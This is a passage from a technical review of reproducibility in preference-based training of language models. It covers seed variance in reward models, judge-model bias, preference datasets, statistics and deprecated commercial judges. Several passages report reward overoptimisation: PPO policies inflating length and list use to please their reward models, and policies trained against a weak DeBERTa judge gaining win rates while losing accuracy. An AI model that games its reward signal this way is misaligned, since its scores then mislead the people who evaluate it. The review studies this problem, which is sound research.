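Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models can differ when only the random seed changes. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text that each copy saw. For each of three tasks, they trained five reward models from each copy with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were the Reddit summaries used by Stiennon and colleagues, dialogue with a helpful assistant,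 and news summaries that had to agree with their source.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on the Reddit pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on the dialogue pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But models with equal accuracy can still make different choices. Two models that are each wrong on 28.6% of pairs could agree on anywhere from 43% of pairs, if their errors never overlap, to all of them, if their errors are on the same pairs.

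Eisenstein and colleagues then tested the reward models on new material using best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes n outputs and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. The policy gets no further training, so any difference in the answers comes from the reward models. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models picked the same Reddit summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Both from the same pretrained copy | From different pretrained copies | Chance |
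|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

The chosen summaries also scored higher on the reward model used to choose them than on other reward models. Taking the best of 64 summaries instead of a single one raised the score by 2.21 points on the model used for selection, by 1.96 on other models with the same pretraining seed and by 1.68 on models with different pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the improvement therefore didn't carry over to a reward model with a different pretraining seed. This shortfall was about 20% at the smallest model size and 26% at the middle one, so larger models did not solve the problem.

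Most teams download a pretrained model and never vary its pretraining seed. Their repeated runs will resemble the first case in the middle columns, where all the models start from one copy, and will understate how much the result depends on the starting model. Differences are likely to be larger in a replication that uses another family of models, such as Huang and colleagues' summariser built on Pythia.

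The reward models also disagreed about the outputs of policies trained with PPO. At intervals during training on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post and compared how the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell over training as each policy became tuned to its own reward model. It fell most with a weak KL penalty and between reward models from different copies.

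A larger T5 reward model scored the finished policies. With the smallest reward models, reducing the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the average score from −0.40 to −1.78. With the largest, the same change raised it from 0.79 to 1.73. Someone who copies the published coefficient but uses a weaker reward model could therefore see the opposite effect.

The use of lists also varied between reward models. In the dialogue task, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After PPO, they appeared in roughly 50% of responses for three of the five reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues compared. A team that trained only one reward model could have reported a strong tendency to write lists or a weaker one, depending on the seed.

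Averaging several reward models in an ensemble reduces dependence on any one of them. With best-of-64 selection on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those from the SFT model 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of five models trained from one pretrained copy, and 90.0% with five trained from different copies.

Ensembles cannot remove errors that all their members share. PPO with an ensemble roughly doubled the length of the Reddit summaries, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. All five members rewarded the extra length. A result that holds across many seeds is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from a flaw in the shared data. The larger T5 model used as the evaluator was also trained on that data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more cases where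 extra optimisation made the outputs worse when they used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on the preference data, as the judge.

### Ten scores for the same answer

Later work has tried to measure the uncertainty for individual answers. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan used ten reward models to score answers from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, on a scale from 1 to 20. For each pair of answers, they calculated the variance of the preferred answer's ten scores and the variance of the ten differences between the preferred and rejected answers' scores.

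| Test set | Median variance of the score | Median variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, so the ten models often gave identical text quite different scores. A model's preference between two answers depends on the gap between their scores, which varied much less. On the reasoning questions, the gaps were nearly the same across models, even though the scores varied as much as on other questions. Preferences did differ on the chat questions, where the typical standard deviation of the gap was about 1.2. If the models put one answer ahead by 1 point on average, a model one standard deviation below that average would score the other answer higher.

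This result is limited evidence about separately trained reward models, because the ten models share almost all their weights. Banerjee and colleagues call them independently trained, but the appendices to their paper and to another version of the study, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), describe a narrower procedure. The team trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and stopped when its loss reached 0.3. They then added nine more reward heads, froze the rest of the network and trained only the heads. Each head has 2,048 weights, so the ten models differ in 20,480 weights out of about two billion. They share every feature the network has learned, and because the heads trained together, they also saw the same examples in the same order.

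That leaves the heads' starting weights as the main source of the spread. If a feature has the same value for both answers in a pair, the head's weight on it shifts both scores equally. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so training never corrects that weight. The weight keeps its random starting value, which would explain why the scores varied so much more than the gaps. Adam could also move a weight by only about 0.02 in 2,060 steps at a learning rate of at most 0.00001. If the heads' starting weights had a spread like the 0.022 in OpenAI's summariser code, much of that randomness would have survived training.

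The ten-head result is good evidence that raw scores from different reward heads are not comparable, but weak evidence about how much ten full reward models would disagree. It could understate that disagreement because the shared network hides differences in learned features, or overstate it because the short training may exaggerate differences between the heads. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 models are better evidence of how much full reward models disagree.

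The 2025 version also measures variation between policies on a large scale. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with ordinary PPO, using the average score of the ten heads as the reward, and evaluated them with a separate, larger reward model. In 29% of the runs, the trained policy did worse than the model it had started from. Another 80 runs used a KL penalty that grew stronger where the heads disagreed, and 5% of those did worse. The average quality of the two groups did not differ significantly, so the gain was in reliability. That gain may not come from tracking disagreement, though. The new method multiplies the penalty by the variance, which was mostly above 3 in the benchmark tests, so the penalty was probably stronger overall. A stronger ordinary penalty might have narrowed the spread as well.

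### Training a new agent on an old reward

In the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, the agent and the reward model learn together, so people's preference labels correct the reward model in the situations the agent currently encounters. Researchers usually judge the result by that agent's performance. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the learned reward function could also train a new agent. They froze the reward function, trained an agent on it from random initial weights, and measured that agent's performance with the true reward, which they knew because they had used it to generate the preference labels.

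Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has to run. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each function. Training the first agents for longer improved their performance but made the new agents perform worse.

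McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the preference data explain this. With 1 million steps, the clips covered bad, middling and good running. With 8 million, they came mostly from good running, so the reward model had few examples of how to get from bad to good. A new agent needs that guidance because it starts out bad. They did not see the same effect of longer training in their simpler environments.

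One of those environments has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely visits the outer room, so the preference data hardly constrain the scores there, and a network can give an unvisited spot a very high score by accident. Over 20 seeds, some new agents did much better than the first agent, and almost as many did much worse, earning close to no true reward. Averaging five reward networks reduced these accidental high scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first. The problem could not be seen in the first agents' results, which were about the same with one network or five. The environment is small enough to calculate each new agent's best behaviour directly, so bad luck in training cannot explain the differences between them.

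The retraining test is separate from an ordinary rerun because a rerun trains the agent and reward function together again. Every rerun might produce a good agent but a reward function that no one else can use. A paper needs to pass the retraining test if it claims to have learned what people want or releases a reward model for others to train on, but not if it offers only a trained agent.

Language-model systems usually finish training the reward model before PPO begins, so they pass a mild form of the test whenever PPO works. The test is mild because the policy normally starts from an SFT model whose outputs resemble those in the preference pairs. Training a different model on a downloaded reward model is a harder test. McKinney and colleagues used simple simulated tasks, and they warn that the changes that helped there might not help at a larger scale.

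### How large a gain has to be

Suppose that a new method and a baseline are each trained n times with different seeds, and that the scores of either method have a standard deviation of s from run to run. The average of n independent runs has variance s²/n. The variances of two independent averages add up when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference has variance 2s²/n, and its standard error is

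SE = s√(2/n).

With s = 2 points and three seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points. If s were known, a difference would normally have to exceed about 1.96 standard errors to pass a two-sided test at the 95% level. Estimating s from the six runs leaves four degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold to 2.78 standard errors, or about 4.5 points.

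| Seeds per method | Standard error | Gain needed at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

With three seeds, even a method that really is 4.5 points better would reach statistical significance only about half the time. A non-significant result from a small rerun is therefore poor evidence that the original gain was false.

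Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If three scores have a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 1.0 to 12.6. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated their method. With variances estimated from three reward models, it produced a worse policy than the starting one in 5.2% of cases, compared with 3.4% when it ignored uncertainty. With five reward models, the figure was 2.3%.

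Selective reporting adds to the problem. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.7 points when s is 2. A paper that compares its own method's best seed with the baseline's average therefore overstates the method's improvement by that much.

The formula also requires the runs to be independent, and many are not. Suppose that changing the reward model's seed and changing PPO's seed each add a spread of 1.5 points. Six PPO runs on a single reward model will show a spread of about 1.5, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.6 for their average. The true figure is √(1.5² + 1.5²/6), or about 1.6, because all six runs share the random variation from that reward model's seed. Training a new reward model for each run would reduce the standard error to about 0.9. For the same reason, McKinney and colleagues' 50 new agents per setting amount to only ten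 independent tests of reward learning.

### Spread measured in 2026

Two papers from August 2026 measured run-to-run variation in current language models. Neither used preference pairs, but their training methods are also used in preference-learning systems.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks comparing training recipes and built five additional datasets before they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The seed determined the order of the data and the initial values of the small added layers they trained. The model always chose its most likely token during testing, so sampling could not affect the scores.

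| Seed | Average score | Logic questions | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation across seeds is 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 6.2 points. The largest effect that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had seen from any change to the data or the recipe was 6.3 points. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. An effect of 3.2 points would require about 40. They did not have the resources for either.

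Two of the three runs gave nearly the same result and the third was far lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than even scatter. The standard-error formula describes this pattern badly at small n, because a team might train three times and never see the failure. Three runs are also too few to estimate how often it happens. The variation also depended on the measure, since the typical reasoning text was entirely in Greek with all three seeds.

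Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that the error bar in most papers reflects the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. With 1,000 questions, that choice gives a margin of about 3.4 points either way. A larger test set would shrink the margin but not the variation between training runs, which was about twice as large in their case.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They rewarded one version for correct decisions and gave the other an additional reward when its decision depended on its written reasoning. In one run of each, the two versions scored 0.520 and 0.549 on a measure from 0 to 1 that gives speaking and staying silent equal weight. The model before this training scored 0.536. When Mendi and Bent repeated an objective with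 several seeds, the scores varied by at least as much as these differences, so they declined to rank the three models.

Researchers have to measure the noise in preference training for their particular system, at the stage where the claimed gain occurs, because these results don't provide a standard figure. In Huang and colleagues' work, for example, the reward models barely varied between seeds, while some of the small PPO policies collapsed.

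### When the software changes between runs

A change in a software library can have the same effect on a run as an unlucky seed. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence sometimes shot up when they used PyTorch's version of Adam. Someone who had switched libraries between runs and saw one such spike could easily have blamed the seed.

Rerunning an old seed with a new library version doesn't show whether the update made an important difference. The new version may round differently or use random numbers in a different order, so the result can change even if nothing important has. A better test is whether the average over many seeds has shifted, but detecting a shift takes as many seeds as detecting an equal difference between two methods. If s, the standard deviation between seeds, is 2 points and a team trains three seeds with each version, it will usually miss a shift of 3 points.

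Suppose that an update adds 3 points to every system's score. If a team takes its baseline from runs made before the update and trains a new, equally good method afterwards, the new method will appear 3 points better. Running more seeds makes this false gain look more certain. If the standard deviation between runs is 2, then with 20 runs on each side the standard error of the difference is only 0.6, and the gain is clearly statistically significant. If the update happens halfway through a set of repeated runs, it raises their standard deviation from 2 to about 2.5, and the team will probably conclude that the method is noisier than it is.

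Library versions can also change the procedure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not reload the added layers of their Qwen models with the versions they had, so they merged those layers into the main weights before each evaluation. Someone reproducing the work with a version that loads the layers correctly would have no reason to merge them, and the resulting difference in rounding might change a few answers.

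Teams can avoid most of this by recording the exact version of every library and retraining the baseline in the same environment as the new method. If results have already shifted, teams can feed the same recorded data through both versions, as Huang and colleagues did with Adam, which takes much less compute than training more seeds. If the versions differ only in rounding, their results should be nearly identical after a single update, so a large gap points to a real change in the procedure.

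## Preference data, judges and benchmarks as parts of the result

Two teams can run the same code with the same library versions, average over many seeds and still get different results if their preference labels or judges differ. The labels are used for training, and the judge, which may be a person or a model, decides whether the trained policy improved. Papers often treat both as fixed, but changing either can reverse a comparison between two methods.

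### Who supplied the labels

A label records one labeller's choice under one set of instructions. Suppose people compare a 20-word summary with a 40-word summary that contains one more fact. Labellers told to reward completeness will mostly pick the longer one, and labellers told to reward brevity will mostly pick the shorter one. The two datasets would contain the same prompts and outputs, but one would train a policy to write longer summaries and the other to write shorter ones. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used GPT-4 to compare DPO with PPO, since the winner depended on whether the judging prompt mentioned conciseness.

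Labellers with the same instructions also disagree, and the 72% agreement on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries limits how well any reward model can do. Let a be the share of labellers who side with the majority on a pair. Two labellers picked at random then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If the share of labellers who side with the majority, a, is the same for every pair, 72% agreement between two labellers means that a is about 0.83. At the other extreme, labellers all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. Agreement of 72% then means that they all agree on 44% of pairs and split evenly on 56%, so the majority choice matches a random labeller's on 44% + 28% = 72% of pairs. Even a reward model that always predicted the majority choice would therefore match single labels only 72% to 83% of the time.

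The largest reward model in Huang and colleagues' rebuilt summariser matched 68.9% of held-out labels. If labellers agreed with each other at about the same rate on those pairs, the model was fairly close to the limit. Without the agreement rate, a reader can't tell whether the gap from 100% comes from a weak reward model or noisy labels.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that most developers of leading models keep their preference pairs private. Public datasets show the pairs, but only a few include human scores for the answers. Others record only which answer was preferred, so a narrow preference looks the same as an overwhelming one.

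Readers can also misunderstand who labelled the data. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes HyPO, a variant of DPO, and places it among methods that learn from human preference pairs. Its main training set is UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs and, according to Djuhera and colleagues, uses ratings from GPT-4. The paper is otherwise quite open, giving the learning rates tried, the exact version of the judge and a link to the code. But someone who relied on the reference to human preferences and hired people to label a similar dataset would be running a different experiment.

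### Simulated labellers

Robotics and game researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the person with a program. Christiano and colleagues did this in many of their experiments, generating labels from the task's true reward. Such labels cost nothing, arrive immediately and are identical for every team that uses the same program and seed. They also have none of the errors found in people's labels.

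Lee, Smith and colleagues, in *B-Pref*, a benchmark from 2021, made the simulated labeller fallible in controlled ways. Their program sees two clips of an agent's behaviour and knows the true reward at every step. It first adds up the rewards in each clip. If both totals are too low, it refuses to answer, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful. If the totals are nearly equal, it declares a tie. Otherwise it prefers clip i to clip j with probability

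σ(b(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)), where R = Σ γ^(H−t) r(t).

Here H is the number of steps in a clip and r(t) is the reward at step t. The constant b sets how consistently the program picks the better clip, and γ sets how much weight early steps get. The program reverses its answer with probability ε. Changing one setting at a time gives six standard labellers.

| Labeller | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
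| Stoc | Picks at random with the probabilities above, with b = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Refuses to compare two poor clips |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip, with γ = 0.9 |

These settings can distort the labels more than they appear to. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten would carry about 65% of the Myopic labeller's total weight. The Mistake labeller gives twice as many wrong answers as Christiano and colleagues allowed for, because they assumed that 10% of answers were random, and half of those would be right. The Stoc labeller's reliability depends on the units of the reward, so rescaling a task's rewards without adjusting b changes how often it errs. It picks the better of two clips 52% of the time if they differ by 0.1 points and more than 99% of the time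 if they differ by 5 points.

Lee and colleagues score a method by dividing the true reward its agent earns by the true reward of an agent trained on that reward directly. If the method's agent earns 800 points and the directly trained agent earns 1,000, the method scores 0.8. They use two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and compare methods that ask the labeller the same number of questions. The methods available at the time did fairly well with the Oracle, which labels perfectly, and poorly with the more realistic labellers. Results from perfect labels alone are therefore weak evidence of how a method copes with labelling mistakes.

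The benchmark is good for checking whether a reimplementation works, because it doesn't require hiring labellers again. It is much weaker evidence of how a method works with people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single flaw on their list matches real behaviour, though users can combine several. More importantly, the benchmark omits differences in what labellers want, because every simulated labeller works from the same true reward. Real labellers want different things, and a task such as summarising a Reddit post has no agreed reward.

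The simulated mistakes are also easy to overcome with more labels. If a labeller reverses 10% of answers at random, the better clip still wins 90% of the time, so additional labels make the right order clearer. People who prefer confident or lengthy answers repeat the same error, and collecting more of their labels reinforces it. Of the six simulated labellers, only the Myopic one, which focuses on endings, has a bias of this sort.

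### Five public datasets with one training recipe

Language models have no true reward to compare against, so researchers share datasets. Djuhera and colleagues tested how much the choice of dataset matters by training the same models with DPO on each of five public preference datasets, keeping the training settings fixed. Two of the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with identical supervised fine-tuning, and six more had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on 14 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code, which do not need a model to judge preferences.

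The table gives the average over all 14 for three of the eight models. UltraMix is a mixture the team built from the other five.

| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | SmolLM-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 50.9 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 49.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 46.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 45.9 |
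| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 | 52.0 |

On Llama, DPO adds 3.9 points with TuluDPO and almost nothing with HelpSteer, so a test with only one of these datasets could have made DPO look either effective or useless. The ranking of datasets also changes between models. The ORPO dataset beats UltraFeedback on Llama, but on SmolLM UltraFeedback adds 3 points while the ORPO dataset leaves the model worse off than without preference training.

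Dataset rankings also reverse between individual benchmarks in ways that averages don't show, so a paper's choice of benchmarks can determine which dataset looks better. Of the original five datasets, Code-Preference-Pairs gives Llama the best score on HumanEval, a test of programming, with 70.7 against TuluDPO's 67.2. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Llama scores 69.9 with Code-Preference-Pairs and 80.4 with TuluDPO.

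The comparison does not separate data quality from quantity. TuluDPO has roughly 270,000 pairs, more than four times as many as UltraFeedback, so some of its lead may come from size. The two datasets are also not independent, because TuluDPO contains a good deal of UltraFeedback.

Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate the quality and difficulty of each prompt, and had a separate reward model, FsfairX, score both answers in each pair. In four of the datasets, FsfairX agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to recognise. In HelpSteer the two scores were often close, so many of its labels rest on small differences. About 35% of HelpSteer's prompts were rated average or worse, while more than 75% of the prompts in the other four datasets were rated good or excellent.

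FsfairX makes errors too, so its disagreement with 20–30% of the labels doesn't show that those labels are wrong. If 90% of the labels were right and FsfairX were right 85% of the time, with independent errors, the two would agree on 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of pairs. They would also agree on 78% if every label were right and FsfairX were right 78% of the time. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, which makes a quirk of FsfairX less likely, but the two models could share a bias. Only new human labels on a sample of the disputed pairs could show whether the original labels or the reward models are usually right.

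If the diagnosis is right, cleaning the data should help. For a first mixture, the team kept pairs with good prompts, removed the very easy ones, and kept only those where FsfairX scored the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. They also set a minimum score for the preferred answer and removed duplicates. The resulting 170,000 pairs beat TuluDPO on six of the eight models, but the average gain across all eight was only about 0.2 points.

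This first mixture did worse than TuluDPO on code and instruction following for both main models. The team found that the filters had removed many requests for information and reasoning questions. They therefore added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 more pairs of the missing kinds, some with prompts of only average quality. The final UltraMix, with 190,000 pairs, beat TuluDPO on all eight models by 1.1 to 2.5 points (1.6 on average).

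UltraMix's wins on all eight models with 30% less data are hard to attribute to luck. But most of the gain came after the team changed the recipe to improve weak benchmark scores, and the final comparison uses the same benchmarks, so the 1.6 points probably overstate what UltraMix would add on new tests. The gain also does not isolate the harm from mislabelled pairs, because the recipe changed prompt quality, topics and duplicates at the same time. Djuhera and colleagues report that filtering on prompt quality or reward alone was not enough.

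The paper's annotations are public, which matters for anyone who wants to rebuild the mixture. The paper puts mathematics at 17% of TuluDPO in one place and at 5.3% in another, in a table of categories tied to instruction following. The text doesn't make clear how the two figures fit together, but readers can count the released labels.

### How a judge produces a win rate

Many preference-learning papers base their claims on win rates instead of benchmarks with fixed answers. The new policy and a baseline answer the same prompts, and a judge model picks the better answer in each pair. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the new policy's answer. It depends on the prompts, the baseline, the judge and the judge's instructions, so a win rate of 48% means very little unless the paper specifies all four.

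Yuan and colleagues use two popular tests of this type. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023 judges the trained policy's answers against its own. Arena-Hard-v0.1 uses the same judge but takes its baseline answers from an earlier GPT-4. Scores of 35% on one test and 25% on the other don't show which set of prompts the policy handled better, because the baselines differ.

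Judges make mistakes, and mistakes shrink real differences. Let p be the true win rate, meaning the share of prompts on which the new policy's answer really is better, and let a be the judge's accuracy. Suppose for now that the judge errs equally often whichever policy wrote the better answer. It then picks the new policy when that policy is better and the judge is right, or when that policy is worse and the judge is wrong:

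observed win rate = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5)

If a judge is right 70% of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. Google researchers used a judge of about this accuracy in a 2025 comparison. On 200 prompts, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.54 × 0.46/200), or 3.5 points. The observed lead of 4 points over 50% is barely more than one standard error, which is too small to distinguish from no gain.

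A perfect judge would show the full 10-point gain on the same 200 prompts, which is nearly three standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting the gain requires about 190 prompts with the perfect judge and about 1,200 with the 70% judge. These figures account only for the choice of prompts and the judge's errors, and variation between training seeds adds further uncertainty.

Inverting the formula gives an estimate of the true win rate from the judge's result. If a judge with a known accuracy of 70% gives a win rate of 54%, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.04/0.4 = 60%. But dividing by 0.4 also increases the standard error, from 3.5 points to 8.8. A team also has to measure the judge's accuracy on its own kind of prompts using human labels, which have errors too.

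### When the judge favours one side

The calculation fails if the judge's errors depend on something that differs between the two policies. Length is a common example. A judge might be right 85% of the time when the better answer is longer and 55% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, its accuracy is 70%, as before. If a new method makes every answer longer but no better, so that the true win rate is 50%, the judge picks the new policy on 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 65% of prompts.

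On 200 prompts this is more than four standard errors above 50%, so a useless change looks like a large, highly significant improvement. The bias can also hide real progress. If the new method wrote shorter answers that were better on 60% of prompts, the same judge would pick them only 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 39% of the time.

To reduce this problem, AlpacaEval 2.0 also reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often the judge would have preferred the model's answer if both answers had been equally long. The raw and length-controlled rates can differ greatly, as in these results from Yuan and colleagues for four direct alignment methods applied to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model.

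| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31.4% | 35.1% |
| CPO | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| SimPO | 40.0% | 38.4% |
| HyPO | 47.9% | 38.9% |

CPO beats DPO by 8.5 points on the raw figures but trails it by 0.2 points after the length correction. The same correction cuts HyPO's lead over SimPO from 7.9 points to 0.5. A paper that reported only one set of figures would describe either two substantial improvements or two ties, depending on which set it used.

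Length doesn't fully explain HyPO's results, since its length-controlled lead over SimPO was between 3.5 and 5.5 points on the other three models in the main experiments. Correcting for length can also take away credit that the policy earned, because some answers are longer due to having more useful material. The two columns are best read together, along with the average answer length.

Other asymmetries work in the same way. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, which a team can counter by showing each pair in both orders. It may also favour text that resembles its own. When the judge's own answers are the baseline, this bias lowers every method's score but distorts the ranking less, unless one method has learned to imitate the judge. That is a realistic possibility, since GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings and a version of GPT-4 often does the final judging.

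### When the judge also trains the policy

The asymmetry is worst when the same judge supplies the training labels and measures the result. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Random Is Hard to Beat* using online DPO, where the policy writes several answers to each prompt during training, a judge labels pairs of them, and the policy learns from those labels before writing more. They tested whether choosing the most informative pairs for labelling works better than choosing pairs at random. They used judges of very different quality and compared each trained policy with its SFT starting point.

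They also measured the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which the judge could not influence. With a weak judge based on DeBERTa, a small language model, policies trained to be harmless often reached win rates above 90%, but some lost more than 10% in accuracy on the standard tests. The policies had learned to produce responses that this judge scored highly, which raised their win rates. With Skywork-Reward-V2, a much stronger reward model, win rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 were only 50–60%.

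A reader who saw only the win rates would choose the first set of policies, and a rerun with the same judge would confirm that choice.

Neither random nor selected pairs were better on every measure. With GPT-5 mini as the judge in the harmlessness experiments, random pairs gave higher win rates, but selected pairs reduced accuracy less. Selection helped most clearly on Gemma-2B. With random pairs and the DeBERTa judge, that model's accuracy fell by 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 because some seeds collapsed and others did not. With selected pairs, it fell by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But selection took about 20 times as long per training cycle.

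These experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and only one way of selecting pairs, so they don't show whether selection works in general. The judge that supplied the labels is no better as a final test than a policy's own reward model, and a team should report at least one measure that involves no judge.

### What a reward-model benchmark can predict

Public benchmarks are a quick and repeatable way to compare reward models, and the DeBERTa results could be read as a reason to choose a model by its benchmark score. These benchmarks usually follow the format that RewardBench made popular, in which the score is the share of labelled answer pairs that the reward model orders correctly. That score leaves out two things that matter once a policy trains on the reward model's outputs.

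Selection can turn a reward model's rare errors into frequent failures. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that 1% of all answers are bad ones to which it gives extremely high scores. It is right on about 98% of random pairs. But the chance that a sample of 64 answers includes at least one of these overrated answers is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, so best-of-64 selection picks a bad answer almost half the time. Reinforcement learning optimizes for high scores even more strongly.

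The scale of the scores matters too, as it did in Rahtz's rebuild. If every score doubles, the benchmark result stays the same, but PPO now maximises

2r − β·KL = 2(r − (β/2)·KL).

Training a policy on the doubled scores therefore has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. Two reward models with the same benchmark result can need different values of β, so a team that uses one value for both may mistake a badly tuned penalty for a bad reward model.

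The evidence from trained systems fits this reasoning. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were almost equally accurate but often picked different summaries. Oh and colleagues found that replacing a very weak judge with a strong one made a visible difference to the policy. So a benchmark can probably help a team avoid a poor reward model, but a lead of one or two points is weak grounds for expecting a better policy. To test the prediction properly, a team would have to train policies on many reward models, tune β for each, use several seeds, and see whether the policies rank in the same order as their reward models did on the benchmark.

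### When a commercial judge disappears

Anyone who saved a copy of a reward model with public weights can run it again, but a commercial judge works only as long as its owner keeps it online. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for both the GPT-4 preview that judged HyPO and the older GPT-4 that supplied the Arena-Hard baseline. Another table in the same list gives 23 October 2026 for the preview. A user in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that the preview was already gone in March.

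Older work has the same problem. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as their judge, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last GPT-3.5 chat models and the remaining 2023 release of the original GPT-4. The newer GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which Oh and colleagues used as their high-quality judges, date from August 2025 and are due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

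Losing the baseline matters less than losing the judge, because the baseline's saved answers can be reused, while the judge has to read new ones. Without the judge, nobody can test a new method in the same way or check HyPO's published 47.9% by training HyPO again. Yuan and colleagues correctly note that their evaluation procedure is public and that others can use it with another capable judge, but that would be a replication with a different judge rather than a rerun.

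A new judge can change the results even if it is better in every way. Suppose the old judge was right 70% of the time and the new one is right 85% of the time, both with symmetric errors. A policy with a true win rate of 60% would score 54% with the old judge and 57% with the new one. A team that compared its new result with the old published one would see a 3-point improvement in a policy that hadn't changed. The official replacement can also change. OpenAI first recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, and a later version of its list recommends GPT-6.1 Sol.

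Researchers can connect old and new results by having both judges mark the same answers while both are still available, but that period can be short. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models, such as HyPO's judge. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the shutdown date was three months after the notice. Some customers can pay for dedicated access after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to help a university group that wants to check one table.

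If the original team saved every answer and verdict, later researchers can run a new judge on the same answers and compare its verdicts with the original ones. If the team saved only the trained models, researchers can generate new answers, but sampling will add some noise. If the team saved none of these, researchers have to retrain the models, and any difference from the published win rate could come from the seed, the data, the software or the judge.

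## Claimed improvements retested under common conditions

Researchers who have to retrain a method anyway can also train competing methods with the same code, data and judge. This removes most of the differences described so far. However, they must also choose hyperparameters, and that choice alone can determine which method ranks first.

### Shared settings or separate tuning

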